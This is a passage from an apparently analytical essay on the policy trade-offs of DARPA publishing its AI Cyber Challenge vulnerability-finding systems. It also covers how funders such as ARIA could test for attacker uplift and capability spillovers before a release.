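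The systems' dependence on commercial models gave defenders some protection at first. Someone who downloaded a system in August 2025 still needed a language model to run it, and Anthropic or OpenAI could close an abusive account. That protection has since weakened because DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight model that UK AISI tested, is comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber skills. Theori mainly used models older than Opus 4.5, namely Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. An attacker could therefore probably run a published system today with an open model at least as capable as those used in the final.

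It is harder to say whether openness has helped defenders. The finalists found the 83 flaws in real software, and they would have had their own systems even if DARPA had kept everything private. They would also have passed any reasonable vetting. The figure is good evidence for funding the teams but little evidence about the value of publishing their code. Since the prize was open only to finalists, the count wouldn't have included what other defenders found with the systems. No comparable count exists for attackers either.

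DARPA might have released the systems in stages, starting with maintainers and security teams and opening them to everyone after the most important projects had run them. The delay would have done little harm, since infrastructure operators have been slow to act. However, DARPA would have had to decide who qualified, and the smallest projects would probably have waited longest.

### Tests before the money was spent

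A funder could have reached most of the verdicts in the table from the programs' rules, without running an experiment. By August 2024, DARPA had decided to publish the systems and had brought in Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to supply general models. Its scoring rewarded inputs that made software fail. ARIA's call likewise specifies what teams must publish and how central AI must be. But the rules reveal little about how much either program would help attackers or advance AI.

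The more useful evidence came after the final. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 on model fees to test Claude Code and about $220 to test a simpler patching agent. Each test also took a week of expert time, and the fuzzing took about 8,900 hours of processor time. DARPA could have gathered some of this evidence earlier by running similar tests on the semifinal's challenges with the models available in 2024, which would have shown what existing tools could do without the competition. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organizers enter such baseline systems alongside the teams.

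DARPA could also have tested for spillovers on a small scale by fine-tuning an open-weight model on the semifinal's challenges, using the automatic scoring as a reward, and then measuring whether the model had improved at hacking or at unrelated programming. ARIA could still run the same test with a sample of proof tasks before it publishes the full toolkit. A small model might learn less than a frontier model would, so a small gain wouldn't prove the release safe, but a large gain would give the agency a reason to delay it.

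ARIA applied one test, a counterfactual estimate, in time to cancel an £18 million grant before awarding it. Dalrymple judged that frontier developers would soon supply the same abilities, and ARIA canceled the grant because the work would have added little to safety. As a test of neutrality, though, the estimate counted in the grant's favor.
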